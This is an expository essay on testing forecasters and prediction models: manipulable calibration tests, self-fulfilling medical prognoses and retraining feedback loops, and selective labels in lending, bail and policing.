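In the model, an ignorant Bob judges a contract by the worst possible data. This makes the result stronger, because even an extreme pessimist would accept the contract. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that contracts which reward Bob when the data support his theory have the same weakness, under a technical condition that limits payments in the distant future.

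Some contracts that punish Bob for unlikely events do deter him if he knows nothing, but not if he knows the true probabilities. In one example, Alice observes one swan per period. She uses Bob's theory to find a number m so large that the theory gives at most a 1% chance that the first non-white swan appears after m or more white ones. She pays Bob 0.02 units for the theory and fines him 1 unit if the first non-white swan does appear that late. If Bob knows the true probabilities, his expected fine is at most 0.01 units, so he accepts. If he knows nothing, he can choose his theory at random, but there is some number that will be larger than m with a probability of at least 98%. If the first non-white swan appears after that many white ones, he pays the fine with at least that probability, so he refuses.

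Here the assumption of pessimism weakens the result. The contract deters Bob only because he fears one particular kind of history, and a less cautious impostor would probably take the money. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs another test that rarely rejects a true theory and no random choice of theories can pass on every sequence.

### Tests that use only the forecasts made so far

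Alice can find m only because she has Bob's whole theory, including what it predicts after a thousand white swans. Most forecasters announce only the next probability. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, study tests that can be applied to such forecasters. A test is future-independent if its verdict on any day depends only on the outcomes observed and the forecasts announced so far. Calibration tests are future-independent, as are tests that compare the probabilities two theories gave to the observed data.

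If a future-independent test rejects the true probabilities at most 5% of the time, a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as they like, on every sequence of outcomes. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature. If Nature chose outcomes at random and the forecaster knew the probabilities, they could announce them and pass at least 95% of the time. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to each of Nature's strategies. A minimax theorem then implies that a single random strategy does almost as well against all of them. The proof doesn't give a practical way to compute this strategy.

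The result depends on three assumptions:

- The test must be unlikely to reject the truth, whatever the truth is. Alice can escape the result if she has good reason to exclude some theories, for example those in which the chance of rain is ever close to 50%.
- The test must be future-independent. Looking a fixed number of days ahead isn't enough to escape the result.
- Bob must know the test, or at least the odds with which Alice will pick each possible test. No single strategy lets him pass all future-independent tests at once.

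Even if Bob has to give a whole theory, a test that will eventually expose him might take longer than Alice can wait. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008), Olszewski and Sandroni show that when any theory is allowed, an ignorant expert can survive any test for any number of periods fixed in advance. If Alice excludes all theories close to some given one, there are tests that Bob can't be sure of surviving beyond a fixed time.

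### Experts who can learn and experts with rivals

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, reply that falsifiability works if a genuine expert can find out more before announcing a theory. In their example, Bob has to name which of two possible states won't occur. Alice pays him 250, and he is fined 600 if the state he named occurs. For 50, a genuine expert can run an experiment that points to the correct state three times out of four.

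Without the experiment, an expert who thinks the two states equally likely faces an expected fine of 300 and loses 50 on average. With it, the expected fine falls to 150 and the expert gains 250 − 150 − 50 = 50. An expert who gives one state a chance of at least two thirds gains 50 or more without experimenting. An ignorant Bob can't run the experiment. His best option is to name a state at random, which loses 50 on average, so he refuses.

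The original contract failed because it had to attract even an expert who found all outcomes equally likely, and a random guess does just as well as that expert. Whitmeyer and Zhang's contract attracts such an expert only because the expert can learn more. It also relies on Bob's caution. If he is wrongly 90% sure of one state, he expects a fine of only 60 and accepts the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that if Alice doesn't know what an ignorant expert believes, no contract can attract every genuine expert and deter every ignorant one.

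Another solution is to compare experts. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which, in a fixed time and without asking for forecasts about data that never arrive. Suppose the chance of rain is 80% on half the days and 20% on the others. Ann knows which days are which, while Ben always says 50%. Both are calibrated. If the more likely outcome occurs on 80 of 100 days, Ann's forecasts assign the whole record a probability more than 200 million times as high as Ben's do.

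Ben can't reliably reverse this by randomising. If Ann's probabilities are right, the chance that his forecasts ever make the record 20 times as probable as hers do is at most one in 20. He can avoid losing badly only by making forecasts close to hers, which would be nearly as useful to Alice. But if neither expert knows anything, one may still win the comparison, so winning is evidence of knowledge only if Alice has reason to think one of them is informed.

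### What to commit to before the outcomes arrive

A learning system's developer should therefore commit to more than calibration, such as a maximum Brier score over a fixed number of cases. No method can guarantee a score below 0.25 on every sequence, because every forecaster's expected score on tosses of a fair coin is at least 0.25. Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem does not apply to this test because the test violates the theorem's first assumption: it would reject an honest forecaster if the outcomes were coin tosses.

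The developer also needs to name a baseline. If it rains on one day in ten, always forecasting 10% gives a Brier score of 0.09 without any knowledge of which days will be wet. A fair baseline would be a method such as K29 that uses only past outcomes, and the developer should state in advance how much better the system will score.

The system should submit its forecasts before it sees anyone else's. Perdomo and Recht describe a method that combines the forecasts of N experts. After T days, its average squared error is at most ln(N)/(2T) above that of the best expert, or about 0.001 with ten experts and 1,000 days. A system that used this method could match the best expert almost exactly by relying on the expert's knowledge instead of its own.

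If the system keeps learning during the test, the developer should also fix its learning rule in advance. The complete program is then a theory in Olszewski and Sandroni's sense, and a tester can run it on histories that never happened. This makes future-dependent tests possible, but having a complete program doesn't show that the developer knows the process, since K29 is also a complete program and can pass calibration tests without that knowledge. The tester can make manipulation harder by choosing the test only after the developer has handed over the program.

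When forecasts influence outcomes, an excellent Brier score may reflect that influence instead of knowledge. In Perdomo's example, a forecaster who always says 0% scores 0.01 because the forecast keeps the event rare. A developer who claims to understand the event should also state in advance how often it would happen under a forecast of 100%. Nobody can test that claim from the record until someone issues that forecast.

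## Medical predictions whose errors are hidden by treatment decisions

Doctors also make predictions that influence outcomes and sometimes determine them. When a person's heart stops, the brain loses oxygen, and resuscitated patients usually reach intensive care in a coma. Doctors then use brain tests to predict whether the patient will recover. If the prognosis is poor, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Even if the patient would have woken up after another week of treatment, the prediction looks correct in the hospital's records.

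### Mistakes that nobody can see

Mertens, King and colleagues (2022), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, describe an invented patient, Hans, who dies at 62 after such a decision. He might have recovered with more treatment, or his brain damage might have been so severe that the prognosis changed only the way he died. Nobody will know which unless an autopsy of the brain can show it. Mertens and colleagues stress that this also undermines the evidence from correct prognoses. Even if Hans's prognosis was right, his death does not support the test behind it, because he would have died after a wrong prognosis too.

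Suppose 1,000 patients are in a coma, and 300 of them would recover if treatment continued. A test gives a poor prognosis to 500 of the 700 who would not recover and to 30 of the 300 who would. Its false positive rate, the share of potential survivors who get a poor prognosis, is 10%. If doctors withdraw support from all 530 patients with a poor prognosis, all of them die, and every poor prognosis appears correct. The only patients who recover are the 270 potential survivors who got a good prognosis, so the measured false positive rate is 0%.

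Doctors and families do see the opposite mistake. In this example, 200 patients given a good prognosis do badly, and may be left with a life they would never have wanted. Mertens and colleagues worry that doctors who regularly see this error and almost never the other will become more pessimistic over time.

The direct way to test a poor prognosis would be to continue treatment and see what happens. But if the prognosis is right, this brings about the outcome the family wanted to avoid, so doctors have good ethical reasons not to do it.

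### How hidden errors reach new tests

One way these errors can spread to new tests is that doctors keep making decisions with the old test while researchers evaluate the new one. Suppose the new test is perfect and gives a good prognosis to the 30 potential survivors whom the old test got wrong. Doctors still withdraw support from these patients because of the old test, the patients die, and researchers record the new test's 30 correct prognoses as errors.

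Seeing the new test's results, or just its equipment at the bedside, may also influence doctors' decisions. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies reported keeping the results from the treating doctors. Once the new test is in use, its readings and the patients' outcomes form a large dataset. A machine learning model trained on it learns which patients doctors gave up on, as well as which patients could not recover.

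The effect may be substantial. Most studies report a very low false positive rate for one established test, which measures the brain's response to nerve stimulation, but an estimate that adjusted for withdrawal of life support was 7.7%. Some studies of coma prognosis report a false positive rate of exactly 0%, and Mertens and colleagues advise reviewers to question such figures.

They make three proposals:

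- Researchers should use adjusted error rates for the old test when they assess a new one.
- Treating doctors should not see research results. If a patient's care requires them, researchers should remove that patient from the study.
- Developers should avoid training models on outcomes that current tests influenced, or at least flag the problem.

The last proposal is hard to carry out because removing those outcomes also removes information. In the example, if researchers drop the 530 patients whose support doctors withdrew, none of the remaining 470 has a poor prognosis, so the measured false positive rate is still 0%. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving such outcomes less statistical weight instead of dropping them. This still requires data on some patients who received treatment despite a poor prognosis, and their doctors may have continued treatment because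 they saw some reason for hope.

### Asking experts what would have happened

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest …*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the missing outcomes. They studied 2,391 adults who were in a coma after cardiac arrest at one US medical centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 were brain-dead or still unresponsive at discharge. The other 1,431 died in circumstances that left their potential for recovery uncertain. In this group, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them in the group because doctors might have held back some treatments.

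Thirty-eight international experts reviewed these cases in groups of three or four, with access to the original brain scans and recordings. Each independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. The results depend heavily on the chance that counts as meaningful:

| Estimated chance of recovery | Cases where at least one expert gave this estimate | Cases where all experts did |
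|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The 63.8% figure that Elmer and colleagues emphasise includes any case in which the most optimistic expert saw at least a 1% chance of recovery, and the median estimate was below 1%. It does not mean that most of these patients would have recovered. If 913 patients each had a 1% chance, about nine would recover.

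The estimates are hard to check. The researchers mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing their outcomes, and no expert put any of these patients' chances at 25% or less. The experts can therefore recognise patients who are likely to wake up. But testing their low estimates would require continuing treatment for many patients with an estimated chance below 1% and counting how many woke up. The experts also knew that the patients in the uncertain cases had died, and they had learned to make such estimates from records with the same hidden mistakes.

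Without expert judgement, the data set only wide limits on the share of good outcomes in the whole group. It would be 26% if none of the 1,431 patients could have recovered and 86% if all of them could have.

The timing of these decisions is also a concern. *Timing of neuroprognostication in the ICU* (2025) recommends waiting at least 72 hours before making a prognosis. In Elmer and colleagues' data, a quarter of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis came within 37 hours of the arrest, and a quarter of the patients who recovered took at least 91 hours to wake up.

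### Patients who woke up late

Hospitals that continue treatment for longer can reveal errors that early withdrawal would hide. Kim, Oh and Lim (2026), in *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors*, studied 213 patients at a hospital in Seoul who were still in a coma after 72 hours. Twenty of them, or 9.4%, later woke up, typically four to five days after their hearts had restarted. Of the 19 who could be followed for six months, 14 had a good neurological outcome. If doctors had withdrawn life support from all 213 patients at 72 hours, no one would have seen that some of them could recover.

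*Distinct Trajectories of Consciousness Recovery During Targeted Temperature Management* describes another group of patients, in which late awakeners made up about 13% of the total and a third of those with good outcomes. Early bedside examinations could not distinguish the late awakeners from patients who never woke.

These findings refute the claim that a coma lasting 72 hours rules out recovery. They do not provide a false positive rate for doctors elsewhere, who normally combine several tests and would not give all such patients a poor prognosis. Kim and colleagues excluded Seoul patients whose life support doctors withdrew in the first 72 hours, and counted some later withdrawals as failures to wake, so the true share of patients who could wake late could be higher than 9.4%. Elmer and colleagues add that even where law or custom prevents withdrawal, doctors may treat a patient less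 intensively if they expect a poor outcome.

Withdrawing life support can also distort trials of treatments. *Young ERC Resuscitation Science Masterclass Journal Club article* (Santos-Miranda, Glassl and colleagues, 2026) summarises a reanalysis of a trial of two heart-rhythm drugs. Doctors withdrew life support from 14% of patients given amiodarone, 14.5% of those given lidocaine and 10.8% of those given a placebo. Among patients who reached hospital, almost 94% of those whose life support was withdrawn died, compared with 28% of the others. The original analysis counted deaths after withdrawal like any other deaths and found no significant benefit from either drug. Other assumptions about what would have happened without withdrawal consistently gave larger estimated benefits, especially for amiodarone, but the trial data cannot show which assumption is right.

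### A higher AUC and more deaths

A hospital that monitors a model's overall performance can miss harm too. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly gives 1. Pizzochero and Ratti's scores for tissue patches were AUCs.

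van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has serious side effects, so a medical centre decides to reserve it for the patients who are likely to live longest. A model predicts who will survive for six months from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. However, fast-growing tumours are also the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

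Suppose there are 1,000 patients of each kind. When everyone received radiotherapy, 50% of those with fast tumours and 80% of those with slow tumours survived. The model ranks every patient with a slow tumour above every patient with a fast one. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of two shares:

AUC = ½ × (share of survivors who had slow tumours + share of deaths among patients with fast tumours)

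Here the second share is the number of deaths in the fast group divided by all deaths. Before the change, 800 of the 1,300 survivors had slow tumours and 500 of the 700 patients who died had fast ones, so the AUC is ½ × (0.615 + 0.714), or about 0.66. The centre then withdraws radiotherapy from the fast group, survival in that group falls to 30%, and 200 more patients die. Now 800 of the 1,100 survivors had slow tumours and 700 of the 900 patients who died had fast ones, so the model seems to have improved, with an AUC of ½ × (0.727 + 0.778), or about 0.75.

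Conversely, a useful model can have a lower AUC after doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model sorts patients into two equally large groups, and without a certain heart drug, 20% of the high-risk group and 5% of the low-risk group have heart attacks. The model's AUC is about 0.67. Doctors then give the drug to the high-risk group, and its rate falls to 10%. The AUC drops to about 0.59 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. A hospital that abandoned the model because of its lower AUC would lose this reduction in heart attacks.

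van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each situation:

| Patients whom the model selects for treatment | Earlier practice | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

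The heart drug belongs in the first row and radiotherapy in the last. Withdrawing life support from coma patients after a poor prognosis also belongs in the last row if doctors previously continued it for everyone in a coma. "Harm" here means only that the recorded outcome got worse, so the table counts a death as harm even if the patient would have preferred it to prolonged treatment.

These results assume that the model uses a single feature with two values, such as fast or slow growth, that earlier doctors treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Real models use many features, and real doctors already treat some patients differently from others, so a hospital can't look up its own case in the table. Even for real models, though, a change in AUC can't be interpreted without knowing how treatment changed. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' numerical experiments,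 some harmful models had a rising AUC even without extreme treatment effects, and the rise was sometimes greater than 0.1.

### Calibrated before and after deployment

A calibration check would have revealed the change in the radiotherapy example. A model fitted to the old records predicts 50% survival for fast tumours, but after deployment only 30% of those patients survive. The heart drug helps patients, but it also makes the model miscalibrated, because the model predicts a 20% risk and only 10% of the patients have a heart attack. If nothing else has changed, the direction of the gap shows whether patients are doing better or worse than before.

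van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group of patients, either the treatment did not change or the treatment makes no difference. The reason is simple. The model's prediction for a group equals the group's old survival rate. If it also equals the new one, survival in that group has not changed, so deploying the model achieved nothing. Good calibration in both periods, which a developer might present as evidence of a reliable tool, is evidence here that the tool was useless for treatment decisions.

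The theorem does not apply to a model that developers retrain after deployment, because its predictions need not match the old records. It also assumes that each predicted value belongs to only one group. Suppose two equally large groups have a predicted survival of 50%, and both lose a treatment that helped one and harmed the other. If their survival rates change to 30% and 70%, the average is still 50% and the model still looks calibrated.

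### Retraining on the records of treated patients

Hospitals often update a model with new patient records when its performance declines. If the model has influenced treatment, those records reflect its effects. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a rule that denies an artificial lung to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the technology improves enough to save some of these patients, the records will not show it, because none of them receive the treatment.

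In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated repeated model updates with data from about 31,000 intensive care stays, in which roughly 10% of patients died. They assumed that when a model wrongly predicts death and the doctor trusts it, the patient receives only palliative care and dies. The false alarm then enters the next training set as a correct prediction.

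At the start, the models wrongly flagged 20% of survivors. After each update, the researchers reset the alarm threshold to keep this rate at 20% in the records, but the true rate can still rise. Suppose 900 patients would survive with treatment. The first model flags 180 of them, and they die, so the records contain only 720 survivors. If the new model flags 20% of patients like those 720, or 144, and all patients like the first 180, its true false positive rate is 324 out of 900, or 36%.

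In one experiment, the AUC on clean test data stayed stable while the false positive rate kept rising, because the model still ranked patients in much the same order but flagged more of them. In another, a model not updated since 1997 outperformed one updated every year on the affected records. Without the feedback, yearly updates worked better.

The false positive rate rose more slowly when the simulated doctors trusted the model less. Leaving every patient the model had flagged out of the retraining data worked almost as well as removing only the incorrect labels. Adam and colleagues also suggest watching for a sudden rise in the share of recorded deaths that the model predicted, even though such a rise looks like an improvement.

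The paper acknowledges that this is a worst case. With full trust in the model and a false positive rate of 20%, mortality would rise from 10% to 28% in the first round, which a hospital would surely notice. A smaller effect spread over years would be harder to spot.

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated the opposite case, in which a model works and doctors save some of the patients it flags. The records then show patients surviving despite signs of a dangerous illness, so the next model underestimates how dangerous those signs are. The researchers used data from 130,000 patients at two hospital systems. They set each model to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it did not flag.

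A single retraining reduced a mortality model's AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and its specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, even when only one in 20 correct predictions led doctors to prevent a death. False alarms therefore rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. Some of the loss may come from the test instead of the model, because the records still included patients whom the model correctly flagged and doctors saved. These patients count as false alarms.

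Across the conditions simulated in the published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% when it was trained after doctors had started using a kidney injury model, because preventing kidney injury also prevented some deaths. When doctors used both models at once, acting on one model's prediction could make the second model's prediction out of date, which reduced the second model's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

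Vaid and colleagues tried recording which patients had received care based on a prediction, and dropping those patients from the training data. Neither fully restored performance. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, dropping the affected patients worked much better, so a fix that works for one kind of feedback may not work for another. Both studies are simulations. In a real hospital, the size of the effect depends on how often doctors follow the model and how often that changes the outcome, and hospitals rarely know either.

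### Sepsis alerts before and after doctors act

Sepsis alerts provide evidence from models in use. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood cultures, antibiotics and a lactate test. If a model alerts them only after those orders, it may rank patients by risk well without giving them new information.

Hundreds of US hospitals used the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. Its AUC in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in 2023. The model raised an alert at some point for about 41% of the patients with sepsis, but for only 14.7% within the six-hour window that the researchers considered relevant, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

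That study also shows how an alert could influence the label used to judge it. Patients counted as having sepsis only if their organ function worsened and a doctor had ordered at least one blood culture and an antibiotic. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders for a patient whose organ function worsens, the patient can count as a confirmed case, whatever caused the decline. Without the orders, the alert would count as a false alarm.

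The second version performed better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four US health systems. When the researchers tested the model against the time when doctors first seemed to recognise sepsis, the range fell only slightly, to 0.80–0.90. For patients it correctly flagged, the model gave its warning a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors seemed to recognise sepsis, depending on the site. These results are good evidence that the model does more than follow the doctors.

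However, the measured performance depends on the choice of cut-off. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that counting only predictions made before orders for cultures and antibiotics slightly reduced the AUC under one definition of sepsis and did not reduce it under two others. But under one of those two definitions, counting only predictions made before the first lactate test reduced the AUC to 0.75. Even when only early predictions are counted, an alert that leads to treatment that prevents sepsis still counts as false.

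### What hospitals and regulators monitor

Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed principles for medical machine learning that the US Food and Drug Administration published in 2021 and 2023, and a paper from the European Medicines Agency. These documents recommend monitoring models after deployment, but mainly for predictive performance, and the radiotherapy model would have passed that check.

van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to monitor changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes as well, including in subgroups chosen in advance. In the radiotherapy example, this would show that patients with fast tumours had lost a treatment and that their survival had fallen from 50% to 30%. A comparison with earlier years can still mislead if other care changed at the same time, so they prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers.

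Hospitals would also need to know which patients a prediction affected. According to Michigan Medicine, Vaid wants health systems to start tracking this promptly and government agencies to issue guidelines. Electronic records normally show whether a patient survived, but not whether an alert changed the treatment. If nobody records this at the time, a developer who later trains on those records cannot tell a false alarm from a death that doctors prevented.

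## Models that decide which outcomes are recorded

A prediction can also go unrefuted without changing any outcome, if it determines whether anyone sees the outcome. The records then contain only selective labels. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as its example. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant.

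### A default rate between 3% and 43%

Suppose a bank approves 60% of its applicants, and 5% of those it approves default. Out of every 100 applicants, 3 default, 57 repay and 40 never get a loan. The default rate for the whole pool could therefore be anywhere from 3%, if all 40 would have repaid, to 43%, if all 40 would have defaulted. Data from more applicants would not narrow this range if the bank kept approving loans in the same way.

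Suppose the bank's model predicts that 20% of the rejected applicants would default, but the true figure is 8%. The model implies a default rate of 11% for the whole pool, while the true rate is 6.2%. Both figures lie between 3% and 43%, so the bank's records can't refute the model. Retraining on approved loans doesn't help, because none of those loans went to the people the model is wrong about.

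The bank would soon discover the opposite mistake. If the model predicted a 4% default rate for a group whose true rate was 8%, the bank would lend to the group, see the defaults and correct the model. Retraining therefore corrects underestimates of default risk but not overestimates. This imbalance may make decision-makers harsher than they should be, according to an article from the Minneapolis Fed. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem from his work for a microlending company. Repayment records showed who was right when the AI system recommended refusing a loan that a loan officer had approved, but there were no such records when it recommended approving a loan that the officer had refused.

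Retraining can make a model worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with an example in which predictions have no effect on outcomes. In lending terms, every applicant would repay, but 90% have a low credit score and 10% a high one. The model's predictions for the two scores must add up to 100%, and it can't rate low scores above high ones. With complete records, its best option is to predict 50% for everyone. But once a model predicts slightly higher repayment for high scores, the bank lends only to applicants with high scores, and all of them repay. Retraining then pushes the prediction for high scores as close to 100% as the model allows, and the prediction for low scores towards 0%. The model ends up almost perfect on its own records but almost completely wrong about the 90% of applicants with low scores. A more flexible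 model could raise one prediction without lowering the other, but it would still have no data on low scores.

Missing outcomes also affect comparisons between groups. Suppose approved women and approved men both default 5% of the time, while 5% of the rejected women and 30% of the rejected men would have defaulted. The bank has been much too strict with women, but its records show the same default rate for both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a measure of disparity based on accepted people does not capture disparities among the rejected.

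### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Testers can work around missing outcomes when some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues call their version of this method contraction. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. Out of every 100 defendants, a lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return, and a strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to return. The tester has the model rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and treats the 10 ranked riskiest as if they had been jailed. If 6 of those 10 are among the 18 who failed to return, only 12 of the remaining 80 failed to return. The model then does better than the strict judge at the same release rate, and the comparison uses only outcomes the court already has.

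The method assumes that the judges see similar defendants, which random assignment ensures. It can only test policies stricter than the most lenient judge. The test also keeps in jail the 10 defendants whom that judge jailed, so the model's result partly depends on the judge's choices. If the model on its own would have released some of them, perhaps because it had no data on how they behaved in court, the comparison is too favourable to the model.

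In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These estimates come from policy simulations, and no court released defendants according to the algorithm.

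*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2024) reports a later trial with less encouraging results, in which judges received an algorithm's risk assessment in randomly chosen cases. The assessments did not make the judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model made them less accurate. The two studies used different data, algorithms and measures of success, so they don't directly contradict each other.

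Random assignment allows an exact comparison between assisted and unassisted decisions, even though many outcomes are missing. Suppose a bank randomly assigns loan applicants to officers with or without AI advice. Per 100 applicants, officers without advice approve 60, of whom 3 default and 57 repay. Officers with advice approve 65, of whom 4 default and 61 repay. Both groups contain about the same number of people who would repay, so the advice causes four fewer wrong refusals and one more wrong approval per 100 applicants, although nobody knows the total number of wrong refusals. This assumes that AI advice affects a loan's outcome only by changing the officer's decision.

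An AI system that decides alone is harder to evaluate because nobody has acted on its decisions. D'Amour explains that the uncertainty comes only from cases that people refused and the system would approve. If the system would approve 10 of the 40 applicants whom the officers rejected, it could make anywhere from 10 fewer to 10 more errors than the officers did on those 10. The other 30 don't affect the comparison, since the system and the officers would both refuse them and make the same mistakes.

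### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders have long used the records of approved applicants to estimate how rejected ones would have behaved, a method called "reject inference". It works if approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded features default at the same rate, and if the lender approves at least some applicants of every kind. The first condition fails when a loan officer rejects people for reasons that the records leave out. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested such an assumption in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

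*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using agreement between experts instead. If all the experts would refuse a certain kind of applicant, the developer records those applicants as defaults. These labels add information when the experts are right. In the lender example, however, they would turn a true default rate of 8% into a recorded rate of 100%, and a model trained on them would appear to confirm the experts' judgement.

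A model's own predictions can give the same false reassurance. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of loans to small Malaysian businesses, trained a model on approved applicants and applied it to 264 rejected ones. The model rated 256 of them as high risk and eight as medium risk. *AI-BAAM* concludes that the rejections were grounded in genuine credit risk. The result shows that the rejected businesses had features associated with default among approved ones. But the bank in the lender example would get a similar result, because its model also rates the rejected applicants as risky, and neither check includes any repayment data for rejected applicants.

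Statisticians can sometimes make up for the missing outcomes with a "shadow variable", a feature that helps to predict default but has no influence on approval once the applicant's other features and true outcome are taken into account. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, looked for one in the records of a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and seen 169 defaults. Without further assumptions, the default rate of all its applicants could be anywhere from 1.7% to 60.8%. Bücker found no usable shadow variable and argues that this was to be expected, because a bank will use any feature that predicts default to choose applicants, and a feature used that way can't be a shadow variable.

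In some fields, people can observe what happens to rejected cases. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* gives the example of a program that trades on cryptocurrency exchanges. If the program decides against a purchase, it can still record the price afterwards. That price may differ from the one that would have followed a purchase, since the purchase itself might have moved the price.

### Reporting bounds

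A tester who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can report the whole range of possible results. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) gives ways to estimate this range for a model's performance when past decisions depended on unrecorded information. A range of 3% to 43% is too wide for most purposes, so researchers narrow it by assuming a limit on how much the hidden outcomes can differ from the recorded ones.

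Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, sets a limit Γ on the odds. If applicants with certain features default with probability p when approved, the rate for rejected applicants with the same features must lie between:

lowest rate = p / (p + Γ(1 − p))

highest rate = Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

Suppose all the bank's applicants have the same recorded features, so that p is 5%. With Γ = 1, the rejected applicants must also default at 5%, which is the assumption behind reject inference. With Γ = 2, their rate can be anywhere from 2.6% to 9.5%, which rules out the model's prediction of 20% for that group. The rate for the whole pool is then between 4.0% and 6.8%, a range that contains the true rate of 6.2%. With Γ = 5, the rejected group's rate can be as high as 20.8%, so the prediction is not refuted. The right value of Γ can't be determined from the approved loans, so the strength of the refutation depends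 on the bank's outside reasons for choosing 2 over 5.

Mansouri applied the method to 390,644 applications from 2012 to the online lender LendingClub, of which 53,367 became loans with known outcomes. Mansouri compared three models by their average squared error on the worst 5% of cases. On approved loans, a model trained to give defaults double weight did best, with an error of 0.661. With Γ = 1, its estimated error for all applicants was 0.813, the worst of the three, compared with 0.805 for standard logistic regression and 0.733 for boosting. These estimates are uncertain because 180,903 applicants had credit scores below LendingClub's minimum of 660, and none of them received a loan. Still, the result shows that a ranking of models based on approved loans may not hold for all applicants.

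A second experiment used only loans with known outcomes and hid about 55% of those outcomes in 20 different ways. With Γ = 1, the method picked one model as better in all 120 comparisons, but picked wrongly in 16. With Γ = 3, which matched how the outcomes had been hidden, it picked the right model in 37 of 60 comparisons on the worst 5% of cases and left the other 23 undecided.

A model with narrow bounds on its error isn't necessarily useful. A model that always predicts a 50% chance of default has a squared error of exactly 0.25 on every applicant, so its error is known without any repayment records. On the worst 5% of cases, its error was lower than that of any trained model Mansouri reports, but boosting had a much lower average error, about 0.135.

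Valdrighi and colleagues assume instead that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. Suppose the chance can change by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of distance between applicants' features. If approved applicants of one kind repay 80% of the time, rejected applicants one unit away must repay between 65% and 95% of the time. The researchers then retrain the model to perform well in roughly the worst case within these limits. In a simulation of 400 rounds of lending, this kept the model closer to one trained on complete records than retraining on approved loans did. But the simulation's developers knew the 15-point limit. A bank with a fixed cut-off can't work out the limit from approved applicants alone, although approving a few applicants at random would help.

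### Patrols that record crime

Police records don't list the crimes that nobody saw or reported, whereas a bank knows which applicants it refused. Predictive policing software uses past records to suggest where officers should patrol. Officers then record crimes in the places they patrol, and the software is trained on those records. One widely used program, PredPol, was based on the assumption that crimes make further crimes nearby more likely, as earthquakes cause aftershocks. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out that such a program predicts where incidents will be recorded, which may differ from where crime will happen.

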